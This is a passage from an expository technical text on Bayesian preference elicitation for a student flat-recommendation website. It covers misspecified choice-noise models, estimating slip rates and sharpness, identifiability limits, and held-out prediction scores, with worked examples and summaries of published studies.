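To find out whether the violations matter for recommendations, the website could estimate each student's w once from pairs and once from sets of three to five, and check how often the two estimates favour different flats. They will sometimes disagree just because each student makes so few picks, so the website should also check how often two about equally precise estimates disagree when both come from pairs. If the first two estimates disagree no more often than that, the designer can safely keep the plain logit model.

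## What does a wrong response model cost?

A wrong response model can make the website's estimate of the student's weights inaccurate or overconfident, or lead it to recommend the wrong flat. Only a wrong recommendation hurts the student directly, and wrong weights do not always lead to one.

### Where the belief settles

If the response model is wrong, there may be no w whose predictions match how the person chooses. Bayes' rule still updates the belief after each pick, and the belief settles on the w whose predictions come closest.

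Let p(x | S) be how often the person really picks x from the set S. A standard measure of how badly w predicts the picks is

D(w) = average over the sets shown of Σ p(x | S) × ln [p(x | S) / P(x | w, S)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the predictions match the real frequencies exactly and positive otherwise. After T picks, the odds of one candidate a against another candidate b are roughly their prior odds times

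exp(T × [D(b) − D(a)])

If a predicts the picks even slightly better than b, the odds in favour of a grow exponentially. The belief therefore narrows around the w with the smallest D, even if that w predicts the picks badly. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves this for a very broad class of models, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) works through the simple case of a finite list of candidates. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) warns that the best-fitting values may not be close to the truth in the respects that matter. If two values fit equally well, the belief can keep shifting between them forever.

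Suppose a student slips on 10% of pairs, whatever the utility gap, but the website uses the logit model with γ = 10. It keeps showing x1 and x4. Any student with w above 0.511 picks x4 90% of the time. The logit model predicts 90% when the gap is ln 9/10 ≈ 0.220, which means w ≈ 0.676, so the belief settles there for all of these students. The table shows what happens to two of them, and what changes if the website also shows x2 and x4 equally often:

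| Student's w | True favourite | Settles at, x1 and x4 only | Recommends | Settles at, both pairs | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | x2 | 0.676 | x4 | 0.624 | x2 |
| 0.95 | x4 | 0.676 | x4 | 0.777 | x4 |

With x1 and x4 only, the estimate is off by 0.27 for the second student, who still gets their favourite flat. It is off by 0.13 for the first student, who gets x4 instead of x2 and loses 0.035. An error in the weights causes a loss only when it changes which flat ranks first, so a large error can be harmless when a smaller one is not.

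The logit program is also far too confident. After 100 showings and 90 picks of x4, its standard error is only 0.025, and it gives odds of about 290 million to 1 against the first student's true w. A program using the correct constant-noise model would still have a uniform belief from 0.511 to 1. It would also recommend x4, but a single pick of x2 over x4 would change its recommendation. No single pick would change the logit program's recommendation, so a system that looks one question ahead gains nothing by showing the pair that would correct it.

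The second pair helps because it changes what the model has to fit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a logit model fitted to pairs finds the closest match to people's real choice frequencies, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The mix of pairs affects how fast the system learns, but it changes the utilities the system ends up with only when the model is wrong.

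### One slip between very unequal options

Now take a person who picks an option that is worse for them by 0.9, purely by accident. Compare their true w with a rival that reverses the gap, so that the accidental pick would be better by 0.9. Under the logit model with γ = 10, the pick multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by

[1 / (1 + exp(−9))] / [1 / (1 + exp(9))] = exp(9) ≈ 8,100

The next table compares this with other response models, and with a slip between two options that differ by only 0.05:

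| Response model | Odds against the truth, gap of 0.9 | Odds against the truth, gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | no limit | no limit |
| Logit, γ = 20 | 66 million | 2.7 |
| Logit, γ = 10 | 8,100 | 1.6 |
| Logit, γ = 5 | 90 | 1.3 |
| Logit, γ = 10, with a 10% lapse rate | 19 | 1.6 |
| Constant noise, β = 0.1 | 9 | 9 |

Under constant noise, one correct answer to any question on which the two weights disagree cancels the slip. Under the logit model, recovery depends on the gaps in later questions. If they are all 0.1, each correct answer restores only a factor of e ≈ 2.7, so the person needs nine more correct answers than wrong ones. Someone who errs 10% of the time would need about 11 questions on average. This slow recovery is a problem for a system that asks about near-ties.

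A 10% lapse rate would prevent most of this damage.

### Constant noise assumed for a logit person

In the opposite case, the person follows the logit model with γ = 10 and the website uses the constant-noise model. When two options differ by 0.05 in utility, the person picks the worse one 38% of the time, but the website treats every pick as nine-to-one evidence for the option picked. If it shows the pair five times, there is a 28% chance that most of the picks will be wrong, in which case it will give odds of at least 9 to 1 in favour of the worse option.

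More picks correct this mistake. Under the constant-noise model, the likelihood is highest for the weights that require the fewest slips. A logit person picks their true favourite more often than any other option, so in the long run the true w requires the fewest slips in every set. The belief therefore converges to weights that give the right favourite in every set shown. This holds for anyone who picks their favourite most often, however their other picks are distributed.

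The constant-noise program ignores evidence about strength of preference. Suppose a logit student with w = 0.55 chooses between x1 and x4 a hundred times and picks x4 about 63 times. A logit program would estimate w to within about 0.016 and recommend x2, the true favourite. The constant-noise program would conclude only that w is above 0.511 and recommend x4. It can still find x2 by asking the student to choose between x2 and x4, but it has to ask about every boundary that matters, while the logit program can estimate w from one pair and calculate the other preferences from it. In larger sets, the constant-noise program also ignores which of the wrong options the person picked.

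### Sharpness set too high or too low

The response model can be right but have the wrong γ, which in theory may do no harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies systems that infer a person's goals from their actions. It proves that, given unlimited data, a logit learner with the wrong γ still ranks everything correctly, because it can scale the utilities to compensate.

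The five-flat example does not allow this, because the weights have to add up to one. Take a student with w = 0.8 and a true γ of 10, who picks x4 over x1 98% of the time. A program that assumes γ = 30 would infer a utility gap of 0.128, settle on w ≈ 0.608 and recommend x2, which is worse for this student by 0.04. With γ = 5, the gap would have to be 0.768, which is impossible, so the estimate settles at w = 1 and the program correctly recommends x4. Setting γ too high moves the estimate towards the point of indifference, and setting it too low moves it towards the extremes. Letting the weights take any size avoids this bias.

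With only a few picks, γ also determines how confident the system becomes. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated people giving feedback on routes through small grids, and measured how much reward a robot lost by acting on its average estimate of their goals. The robot did much worse than one with the correct γ when the simulated people were noisier than it assumed, but only slightly worse when they were less noisy. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring towards a low γ when it can't be estimated well.

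This is sensible advice for a short session, since a low γ limits the effect of each mistake. But a low γ is not always safe for someone who never errs. They argue that it is, because the true utilities are always among the best-fitting ones, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the logit formula. Suppose the student with w = 0.55 never errs and sees two pairs equally often, picking x4 over x1 and x2 over x4 every time. A program with γ = 1 will settle at w = 1 and recommend x4, even though the student always chose x2 over it. This happens because the gap between x1 and x4 changes much faster with w than the gap between x2 and x4, so the first pair dominates the fit.

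### When a small error in the model becomes a large error in the weights

No response model will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly right one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic theorem and an optimistic one.

The pessimistic theorem applies when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves arbitrarily close to the model in every situation but has goals far from the inferred ones. This is true even if every action in the data is the person's most likely one.

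In their example, the person picks a number from 0 to 1. The system observes a single pick of 1 and infers that the person likes high numbers. In fact they like low numbers but have a very strong, inexplicable tendency to pick from a tiny range around 1. This tendency hardly affects the overall divergence between the person and the model because the range is so narrow, but the only data point falls within it.

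Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the person's odd behaviour has to match the observed data exactly. The construction also fails for a fixed list of flats. In a set of two to five options, a large error can't be confined to a tiny range, so a small divergence means that all the predicted frequencies are nearly right.

But a model that predicts nearly the right frequencies can still give the wrong weights if the picks barely depend on w. With γ = 1, a student who picks x4 over x1 50% of the time should have w = 0.511, and one who picks it 55% of the time should have w = 0.662. An error of five percentage points in the model's predicted frequency could therefore change the estimate of w by 0.15.

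The optimistic theorem rules out this kind of sensitivity by requiring the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards in the weights at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions at the true weights. Hong and colleagues require this curvature for both the real person and the assumed model. When the number of picks is very large, a shorter argument needs this curvature only for the assumed model.

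Let w be the true weight and ŵ the one on which the belief settles. Since the average log-likelihood has its peak at ŵ and curves downwards at a rate of at least c, its value at w is at least (c/2)(ŵ − w)² lower. But no predictions can score better on average than the person's real pick frequencies, and the predictions at w score only D(w) below those. The drop from ŵ to w is therefore at most D(w), which gives

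(ŵ − w)² ≤ (2/c) × D(w)

The curvature condition only has to hold between w and ŵ. For the student with w = 0.55 who slips at random and sees only x1 and x4, c is about 15.9 and D(w) is 0.195, so the estimate can be off by at most 0.157, and it is off by 0.126. For the student with w = 0.95, c falls to 0.51 because someone with such strong preferences should almost always pick x4. The bound is then 1.01, which is more than the full length of the scale. The error is proportional in both cases, but the guarantee is useful only if the picks are sensitive to the weights.

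Hong and colleagues also ran tests with simulated and real people. In three grid worlds, simulated people walked past pools of lava to a target, and either underestimated the risk of a misstep or cared too little about later rewards. In the computer game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, the error in the inferred goal grew steadily with the error in the model of the person.

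For the test with real people, the researchers recorded ten players of Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The inferred goal became more accurate as the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. This is encouraging, but the assumed model moved in a straight line towards the correct one. A researcher who improves a model one feature at a time doesn't know which direction that is. The system also had to infer only one number in each test, either the size of a reward or the position of the landing pad. With ten attributes, an error in the model could distort the trade-offs between them, which tests with a single unknown cannot measure.

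### Errors that are not random

The wrong models so far all assume that errors are independent. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with more systematic faults, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and compared learners that knew the fault with learners that assumed logit noise.

Learners that knew the person's fault often did better than learners watching a perfectly rational person. In 20 small random environments, every fault except a distorted view of gains and losses gave this advantage when it had the right strength. A simulated driving test shows why. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed, so watching them revealed almost nothing about that preference. Short-sighted drivers merged if they cared little about speed and left the road to overtake if they cared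 a lot. With four possible sets of preferences, the learner typically gave the true set a probability of 50% after watching the most short-sighted drivers and 25%, no better than a guess, after watching the most far-sighted ones.

With some of these people, the logit learners did worse than if they had ignored the data and kept their prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they have not noticed a larger one further away. The logit learner infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to them. A learner given the right kind of fault often beat the logit learner, even when the fault's assumed strength was wrong. But all these people were simulated, and real people may combine several faults that nobody has identified.

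Like set effects, systematic errors do not cancel over many picks. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the system is given this person's preference for a short walk, the logit model treats each longer walk as a separate mistake and still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day.

In preference elicitation, the same assumption produces false confidence. Suppose a student wrongly believes that no bus runs from x4 to the campus, and so always picks x1. The website treats every click as new evidence that the student cares about being close to campus, although all the clicks result from one mistake about the bus.

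### When chosen questions lose their advantage

Errors in the response model can also lead to a poor choice of questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines this for moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. It cites a study in which people departed from their usual answer on 10–18% of some repeated kidney questions, and in which many people's weights changed from day to day.

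They simulated people with linear utility functions, asked each of them between 5 and 50 questions, and measured how well the learned weights predicted answers to 1,000 other comparisons. One program chose its questions at random, and another used a Bayesian method to choose the questions expected to be most informative.

When Keswani and colleagues added noise to the difference in utility, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even at high noise levels. When they instead drew new weights for every question around a fixed average, as in the random preference model, the method did about as well as asking random questions at almost every noise level.

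A likely reason is that the choice of options affects the two kinds of noise differently. If the noise has a fixed size, a program can make the answer clearer by showing options that differ more. If the weights themselves vary, larger differences between the options increase the noise as well as the signal, so choosing the options carefully helps less.

Chosen questions did worst after a lasting change in preferences. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, they were no better than random ones and sometimes worse, because each new question depended on answers that no longer applied. They also lost most of their advantage when the utility function had the wrong form, for example when the simulated people used simple if-then rules or considered attributes the program could not see. Keswani and colleagues did not test real people, so it is unclear how often these failures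 would occur in practice. But a website could easily guard against them by mixing in a few random sets.

### What optimists and pessimists rely on

The optimists assume that people usually pick what is best for them. Skalse and Abate prove that a logit learner will then identify the best option, even if the errors do not follow the logit model, as long as some utility function reproduces the observed frequencies. For a single set, this holds because the fitted utilities rank the options by how often the person picks them. The noiseless model has no such guarantee under any kind of misspecification.

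The condition about frequencies is hard to meet, however, because a linear function with a few weights cannot reproduce every pattern of choices. The guarantee also does not extend to options that the person never saw, which is why the student with w = 0.55 could get the wrong flat after a hundred showings of x1 and x4. The logit program matched the frequencies perfectly and correctly ranked x4 above x1, but x2 was not in the set.

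The pessimists rely on cases where no utility function of the assumed kind fits the picks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an extreme example with four options. Option b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94%, and c beats b 64%, so the preferences form a cycle. On average, the log-odds favour a and b over c and d, but the best logit fit gives a and b the lower average utility. Few people choosing a flat are likely to have such strongly cyclic preferences, so the example shows what is possible more than what to expect.

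A more common problem comes from pooling many people's clicks. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that, when people's tastes differ, a single logit fit converges to a Borda ranking, which orders options by how often they beat the others, so even unlimited data does not recover people's average utilities. A website that builds its prior from pooled clicks could therefore start with the wrong average utilities for every new student.

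Some researchers try to change how people answer instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that teaching people about a particular preference model made their answers fit it better. This could work for paid annotators, but students looking for a flat are unlikely to sit through training, and the training might change what they choose without changing what they value.

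For flats, the optimists seem right that random slips rarely do much harm, as long as the website uses a lapse rate and varies the sets it recommends. The pessimists have the stronger case on systematic errors, including people's bias towards compromise options, because more data only narrows the estimate around the wrong weights.

The website can't detect this from the belief alone, but it can compare the model's predictions with the student's actual picks. For the student with w = 0.95 who slips at random, the logit program settles at 0.777 when given picks from both pairs. It then predicts that the student will pick x4 over x2 58% of the time, but the student does so 90% of the time. If the website shows only x1 and x4, the program's prediction is exactly right, so the website can detect the error only by showing a second pair.

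## Can the noise be learned from the same choices?

In the calculations so far, someone chose β or γ before the student's first click. The website could instead treat the noise as one more unknown, give it a prior, and update it together with w:

P(w, β | all picks) ∝ P(w) × P(β) × P(pick 1 | w, β, set 1) × … × P(pick T | w, β, set T)

The logit version uses γ in place of β. Each particle then has values for both the noise and w. The website averages over both to rank the flats, so uncertainty about the noise carries over into the estimate of the weights. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method on the choices of language models. It warns that a change in one kind of unknown can offset a change in the other, as happens with strength of preference and careless clicking when the logit model is applied to people.

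### Contradictions reveal the slip rate

Take constant noise with pairs of flats, and let the prior on β be proportional to (1 − β)⁸. This prior has an average of 0.1 and puts only 0.2% of its probability above one half. Suppose that one weight needs e mistakes to explain T picks and another, equally likely at the start, needs e + 1. Averaging over β makes the second weight less likely by a factor of

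(8 + T − e) / (1 + e)

With β fixed at 0.1, this factor is always nine. When the program learns β, it depends on how consistent the student has been:

| Picks so far | Mistakes needed by the best-fitting w | Slip rate if that w is right | Factor for one more mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 9 |
| 20 | 0 | 3% | 28 |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 8.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 20% | 3.8 |

A careful student's clicks therefore become stronger evidence, and a careless student's clicks become weaker.

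The program can learn the slip rate β only if the student's answers can contradict each other. The simplest way to allow this is to repeat some pairs. Since a student reverses a repeated choice with probability 2β(1 − β), three reversals in ten repeats imply a β of about 0.18, give or take 0.11.

Logically linked questions also work. The website can ask about x1 and x2, x1 and x4, and x2 and x4, which allows eight combinations of answers. Only four fit any value of w. Some of the others are cycles, such as x2 over x1, x1 over x4 and x4 over x2, which no utility function can explain. Another gives the consistent ranking x4, x1, x2, but would require w to be both above 0.667 and below 0.466. This second kind of contradiction depends on the linear formula, so if the formula is wrong, the program may count a real preference as a slip. With β = 0.1 and w = 0.8, the three answers contradict each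 other 18% of the time, exactly as often as two answers to a repeated pair. Linked questions take one more question than a repeated pair, but the student can't simply repeat a remembered answer.

Efficient questioning avoids such checks. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a method that skips every pair whose answer follows from earlier answers by transitivity. The resulting ranking is always consistent, even if the person made a mistake.

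A student may also reverse a choice because they learned something between the two clicks, rather than by mistake. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers often assume a reversed choice is noise without examining it from the person's point of view. The website could ask the student why they changed their choice.

### A unit for sharpness

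Under the logit model, the picks determine only the product of γ and the utilities, so the designer has to fix a unit before γ means anything. Money is a convenient one. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers options that come with payments, where each person's unknown sharpness is also the coefficient on money. For flats, the designer can measure utility in pounds of monthly rent:

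| | Coefficient per £1 of rent (γ) | Coefficient per extra 10 m² | Value of 10 m² | Error rate at a gap worth £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.02 | 0.8 | £40 a month | 12% |
| Student B | 0.01 | 0.6 | £60 a month | 27% |

Student A has the larger coefficient on space, but B would pay more for it. The website can now compare what the two students would pay and how large a loss each tends to overlook. It still can't determine whether £40 matters equally to both. A student whose parents pay the rent would also have a small coefficient on rent, and so would look careless.

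If everyone shares the same utilities, fixing one scale for those utilities makes people's sharpness comparable. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for paid workers who compare items online. Each worker has their own sharpness γ, which can be negative for someone who deliberately answers wrongly. In one data set, about 4,100 workers judged which of two faces was older, and learning each worker's γ raised the share of pairs ordered correctly from 79.0% to 79.2%. In a smaller data set on which of two texts was harder to read, the share rose from 68.0% to 69.6%.

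The gain for faces may be small partly because the organisers had already removed workers who failed test questions. The gain was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who clicked at random or cheated. But ages and reading levels have correct answers, so a worker who disagrees with the rest is probably wrong, whereas a student who disagrees with other students about flats may just have different tastes.

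### The same picks, opposite preferences

A prior on β or γ assumes the form of the noise is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system can learn from behaviour without this assumption. They allow the response model to be any rule that turns a utility function into behaviour. They also suppose the system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

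They prove that every utility function then fits the behaviour. The proof is very short: take any utility function and pair it with a response model that ignores utility and always produces the behaviour in question. For a student who keeps picking x4, all of these explanations fit:

- The student likes space and usually picks what they like.
- The student values nothing and clicks on x4 out of habit.
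- The student values whatever they click on and never makes a mistake.
- The student hates large flats and reliably picks the one they like least.

Preferring the simplest explanation hardly helps to choose between these explanations if simplicity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits can generate the behaviour, by applying its response model to its utility function, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The habit explanation and the explanation that the student values every click each add only a few lines to that shortest program, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the utility function and the response model also adds very little, so the explanation that the student hates large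 flats is about as simple as the explanation that the student likes them.

A sensible explanation also has to specify which picks are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that this extra detail makes the sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones. They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, and that it cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour.

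The models for the five flats already contain such assumptions. Suppose that a student picks x4 over x1 nine times in ten. Under constant noise, β = 0.1 implies that w is above 0.511, while β = 0.9 implies that it is below. Requiring β to be less than one half excludes the second explanation. An assumption about utility can also exclude it. If nobody prefers the smaller of two otherwise identical flats, the website can show x1 with x6, the slightly larger flat at the same distance. A student with β = 0.9 would usually pick x1, so if the student reliably picks x6, β is not 0.9.

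Milder versions of the problem survive these assumptions. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of each choice between two options as

log-odds = default + attention × utility gap

The default includes habits and the influence of the layout, and both the default and the level of attention can differ from pair to pair. Xing proves that for any utilities and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choice frequencies exactly. An even split between two flats may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better but the student has not noticed why, perhaps because the photographs don't show the road outside.

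More choices of the same kind do not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof. Suppose two people would produce identical data but should get different recommendations. Any method would recommend the same things to both with the same probabilities, so it would be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. The paper adds that this does not rule out learning personal preferences, but the missing information has to come from another source.

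### Modest assumptions and where they fail

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two ways around the theorem in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Both assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. The first also assumes that the person is close to optimal. The second gives the system some tasks where it already knows what the person wants, so that it can learn how they err and apply this to other tasks.

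One study simulated people with faults such as short-sightedness and overconfidence who moved around small grids, and trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned. Learning the fault could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and the resulting loss was larger than the gain from learning the fault.

That drawback matters less for flats, because picking from a short list requires no long plan and the response model needs only one or two noise parameters. The website also has tasks with known answers, such as the choice between x1 and x6. It can partly test its assumptions, because the response models predict different patterns of reversals.

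Armstrong and Mindermann's objection poses little difficulty for estimating random error, because the website can count the contradictions that random errors produce. The objection is much more serious for consistent errors. The student who wrongly thinks that x4 has no bus never contradicts themselves, so no prior on β or γ will reveal the mistake.

### Noise that depends on the question

A single noise parameter for every question may also be too simple. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the standard way of training AI systems on human comparisons uses a single fixed sharpness and treats all errors as uniform noise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives one reason this could fail. A fully rational person with two competing aims and no settled way to trade them off looks noisy when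 forced to choose, and the apparent noise differs from one pair of options to the next.

A model that ignores such differences can rank the wrong option first. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but people pay far more attention when they compare B with C. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the best logit fit ranks B above A because B beats C so often.

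There is a test for this. If one sharpness applies to every pair, the log-odds around any cycle must sum to zero:

ln odds(A over B) + ln odds(B over C) + ln odds(C over A) = 0

In the example, the sum is about 2. Xing found cycles beyond sampling error in votes on the AI comparison site Arena, but these votes come from many people, whose different tastes could also produce cycles. The test misses any bias that adds the same amount to an option's score in every pair, as flattering photographs of a flat might.

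Three models from 2026 let the noise vary with the question, but only one was tested on people answering its questions live.

**Distance from the person's ideal.** Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, represent a person as a point among the options and assume that they prefer whatever is nearest. If D(x) is the squared distance from that point to option x, the logistic form of their model is

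P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[D(y) − D(x)] / [s·√(D(x)² + D(y)²)]))

The same gap in squared distance matters less when both options are far from the ideal. With s = 0.1, a person chooses the worse option 1% of the time when the squared distances are 1 and 2, but 48% of the time when they are 101 and 102. The best questions therefore use moderately different options.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, a simulated robot, and the recorded answers of three people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. On the summaries, their quick method of choosing questions predicted preferences about as well as a much slower search. But they set s in advance instead of learning it, and they compared ways of choosing questions, not models of noise, so the results don't show that people err in this way.

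**Attention to each attribute.** In *Asking Smarter Questions*, each attribute has its own attention setting a for each question:

P(x | w, S) ∝ exp(a₁·w₁·x[1] + … + aₙ·wₙ·x[n])

The choices determine only the product of a person's attention to each attribute, a, and the weight they place on it, w, so we can't tell from them whether the person ignored an attribute or doesn't care about it. The robot avoids this by telling people which attributes to look at and setting a to zero for all the others.

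Twelve people answered questions about how a robot arm should carry a cup of coffee. The researchers had told them the goals in advance, so they could score what the robot learned. Explanations given with the questions significantly improved the score, as did a prior that was vague about features neglected in earlier teaching. People found the questions easier with an explanation. In simulations, the prior alone improved the result by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. But when only one feature was unclear, the explanations helped less, because the robot could not learn from the answers how to balance that feature against the others. The researchers did not check whether people ignored the other features, and one participant said they liked balancing them.

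**Distance from the current state.** Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that suggests changes to a design, which the user accepts or rejects. In their main test, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ·[gain − c·d²]))

Here d is the distance between the proposal and the current design, and c is how hard the user finds it to judge distant proposals. Distance makes people more likely to reject a proposal, but it doesn't make their choices more random. With c = 0.3, a proposal one step away needs a gain of 0.3 to have an even chance of being accepted, and a proposal four steps away needs a gain of 4.8.

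The assistant keeps a joint belief about the user's preference, c and γ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about c is one the user will probably reject. An assistant that chooses proposals only for their chance of being accepted will therefore learn about c slowly. They tested the model only on simulated users. When distant proposals were hard to judge, an assistant that planned two steps ahead reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for one that planned one step ahead. When distant proposals were easier to judge, planning two steps ahead brought no gain.

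### The price of another parameter

Estimating each noise parameter takes questions that could have been used to learn w. At β = 0.1, ten repeated pairs give a standard error of 0.076 for a student's slip rate, nearly as large as the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 takes about 64 repeats.

The sharpness γ is just as hard to learn. Even if the website already knew every utility gap, ten well-chosen picks would leave a standard error of about 48% on γ, and reducing this to 20% would take 57 picks. The best pairs for learning γ have a gap of about 2.4/γ, where the student picks the worse flat 8% of the time. The website learns nothing about γ from a perfect tie, because the student picks each flat half the time at any sharpness, so it learns least about γ from the near-ties that are best for locating w.

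A model in which the noise depends on the question has more unknowns to estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes the noise a function of the context, with its own unknown weights, and notes that estimating these together with the preferences is difficult. In simulations by Shejole and colleagues without deliberately wrong answers, accounting for each person's reliability improved the results when data were plentiful but made them slightly worse when data were scarce.

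Data from other people can replace most of these repeated questions. If each of 1,000 students sees one repeated pair, the website can estimate their average slip rate to within about 0.01. Two or more repeats per student would also show how much the rate varies between students, which gives the website a prior for the next student. Suppose that slip rates average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a new student's ten repeats give an estimate of 0.2. The combined estimate is about 0.13, because the student's own data get 30% of the weight.

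The website has to build this prior by comparing each student's choices with that same student's other choices, or it will mistake differences in taste for noise. It can also use other people's data to learn w faster, which leaves more questions for estimating the noise. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few basic utility functions from many people and then needs only a few comparisons to find the mixture of them that fits a new person.

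A shared estimate may be nearly as good as a personal one. Among the simulated assistants that looked only one step ahead, the one that used the population's values for c and γ succeeded in 20.0% of runs, and the one that learned each user's values succeeded in 21.5%. This difference is well within sampling error. For a student who sees about a dozen sets, the website should probably start with the population's noise and adjust it only slightly.

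### A design that identifies both

A website could learn noise and preference together by using a few of those dozen sets to measure the noise. It should show the rent as a number on every flat, so that γ has a unit. Most sets would still be chosen to help the person find a flat. Two would repeat earlier sets, one with a small estimated gap and one with a moderate gap, after several other sets and with the flats in a new order. Another would pair a flat with one that dominates it, with no third flat, so that the worse one can't act as a decoy.

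With data from many students, the website could estimate γ from the reversals on the moderate gaps, and the lapse rate from how often students picked the worse flat. If near-ties produced no more reversals than moderate gaps, that would be evidence for constant noise. After a reversal, the website could ask whether the student had changed their mind or clicked by mistake.

The website could find differences that students overlook by showing a random half of them some pairs of flats with photographs alone, and the other half the same pairs with a short list of the differences added. If the list turns an even split into a clear preference, the flats were not equally good. The same approach works for mistaken beliefs. If a student keeps rejecting x4, the website can tell them which bus goes to the campus and show the pair again.

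## How well do the learned utilities predict people's later choices?

The website's estimates are useful only if they predict what the student will choose next. To check this, a researcher can hide some of a real person's choices, train the program on the rest, and score its predictions of the hidden ones. The program must not use the hidden choices for anything, including setting β or γ.

### Accuracy and log-loss

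Accuracy is the share of hidden sets in which the person picked the option that the program considered most likely. It ignores how confident the program was. Log-loss takes this into account. It is the average, over the hidden sets, of

−ln P(the option the person picked)

Lower scores are better. A program that gives every option the same probability scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on pairs and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 on sets of three.

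Two programs with the same accuracy can have very different log-losses. For example, a student with w = 0.55 who follows the logit model with γ = 10 picks x4 over x1 63% of the time. If a logit program and a constant-noise program both have the exact value of w, both predict x4 every time and are right 63% of the time. The logit program gives x4 a probability of 63%, for an expected log-loss of 0.66. The constant-noise program gives it 90%, for an expected log-loss of 0.92, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option 50%. A noiseless program gives x4 a probability of 100%, so its log-loss would be infinite the first time the student picked x1.

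Noise also limits how accurate predictions can be. If a student picks the option they like less in 10% of pairs, even a model with their exact utilities and error rate will be right only 90% of the time, with a log-loss of 0.33. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible for one person and poor for another, and only asking them the same questions again can show which.

### What simulated people leave open

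A simulated person makes errors in whatever way the researcher programmed. If the learner assumes the same response model, a good score shows that the method works when that assumption is true, but not whether real people choose that way. Chen and Liu measured how far their estimates were from the simulated person's true utilities, which they had set themselves. This can't be done for a real person, whose true utilities are unknown.

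The noise programmed into a simulation can even determine which method performs best. In the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, chosen questions did better than random ones when the noise was in the answers, but mostly not when it was in the weights. We need real people's answers to tell which simulation is more realistic.

### Seven sets of human choices

*Agentic-Priors* directly tests how well a logit learner predicts people's held-out choices, using seven public data sets on transport, cars, beer and credit cards. The researchers set aside 100 people from each data set. For each person, they hid three choices and revealed the others to the learner one at a time, scoring its predictions of the hidden three after each step. They repeated this with five random orderings of the person's choices. The utility weights could take any size, so the learner estimated how consistently each person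 chose the higher-utility option as well as their trade-offs.

The study compared different priors. One came from a language model, which read a short description of the person and estimated, for example, how much they would pay to save an hour of travel. Another came from the choices of everyone outside the test group. The table gives the scores before the first revealed choice and after the last one that every test person had:

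| Choice | Choices revealed | Accuracy, language-model prior | Log-loss, language-model prior | Accuracy, population prior | Log-loss, population prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, maglev or car (Switzerland) | 6 | 63% → 72% | 0.85 → 0.62 | 69% → 77% | 0.75 → 0.56 |
| Walk, cycle, public transport or car (London) | 3 | 62% → 81% | 1.13 → 0.64 | 71% → 84% | 0.76 → 0.50 |
| Three cars (US) | 12 | 52% → 68% | 0.99 → 0.76 | 64% → 73% | 0.80 → 0.66 |
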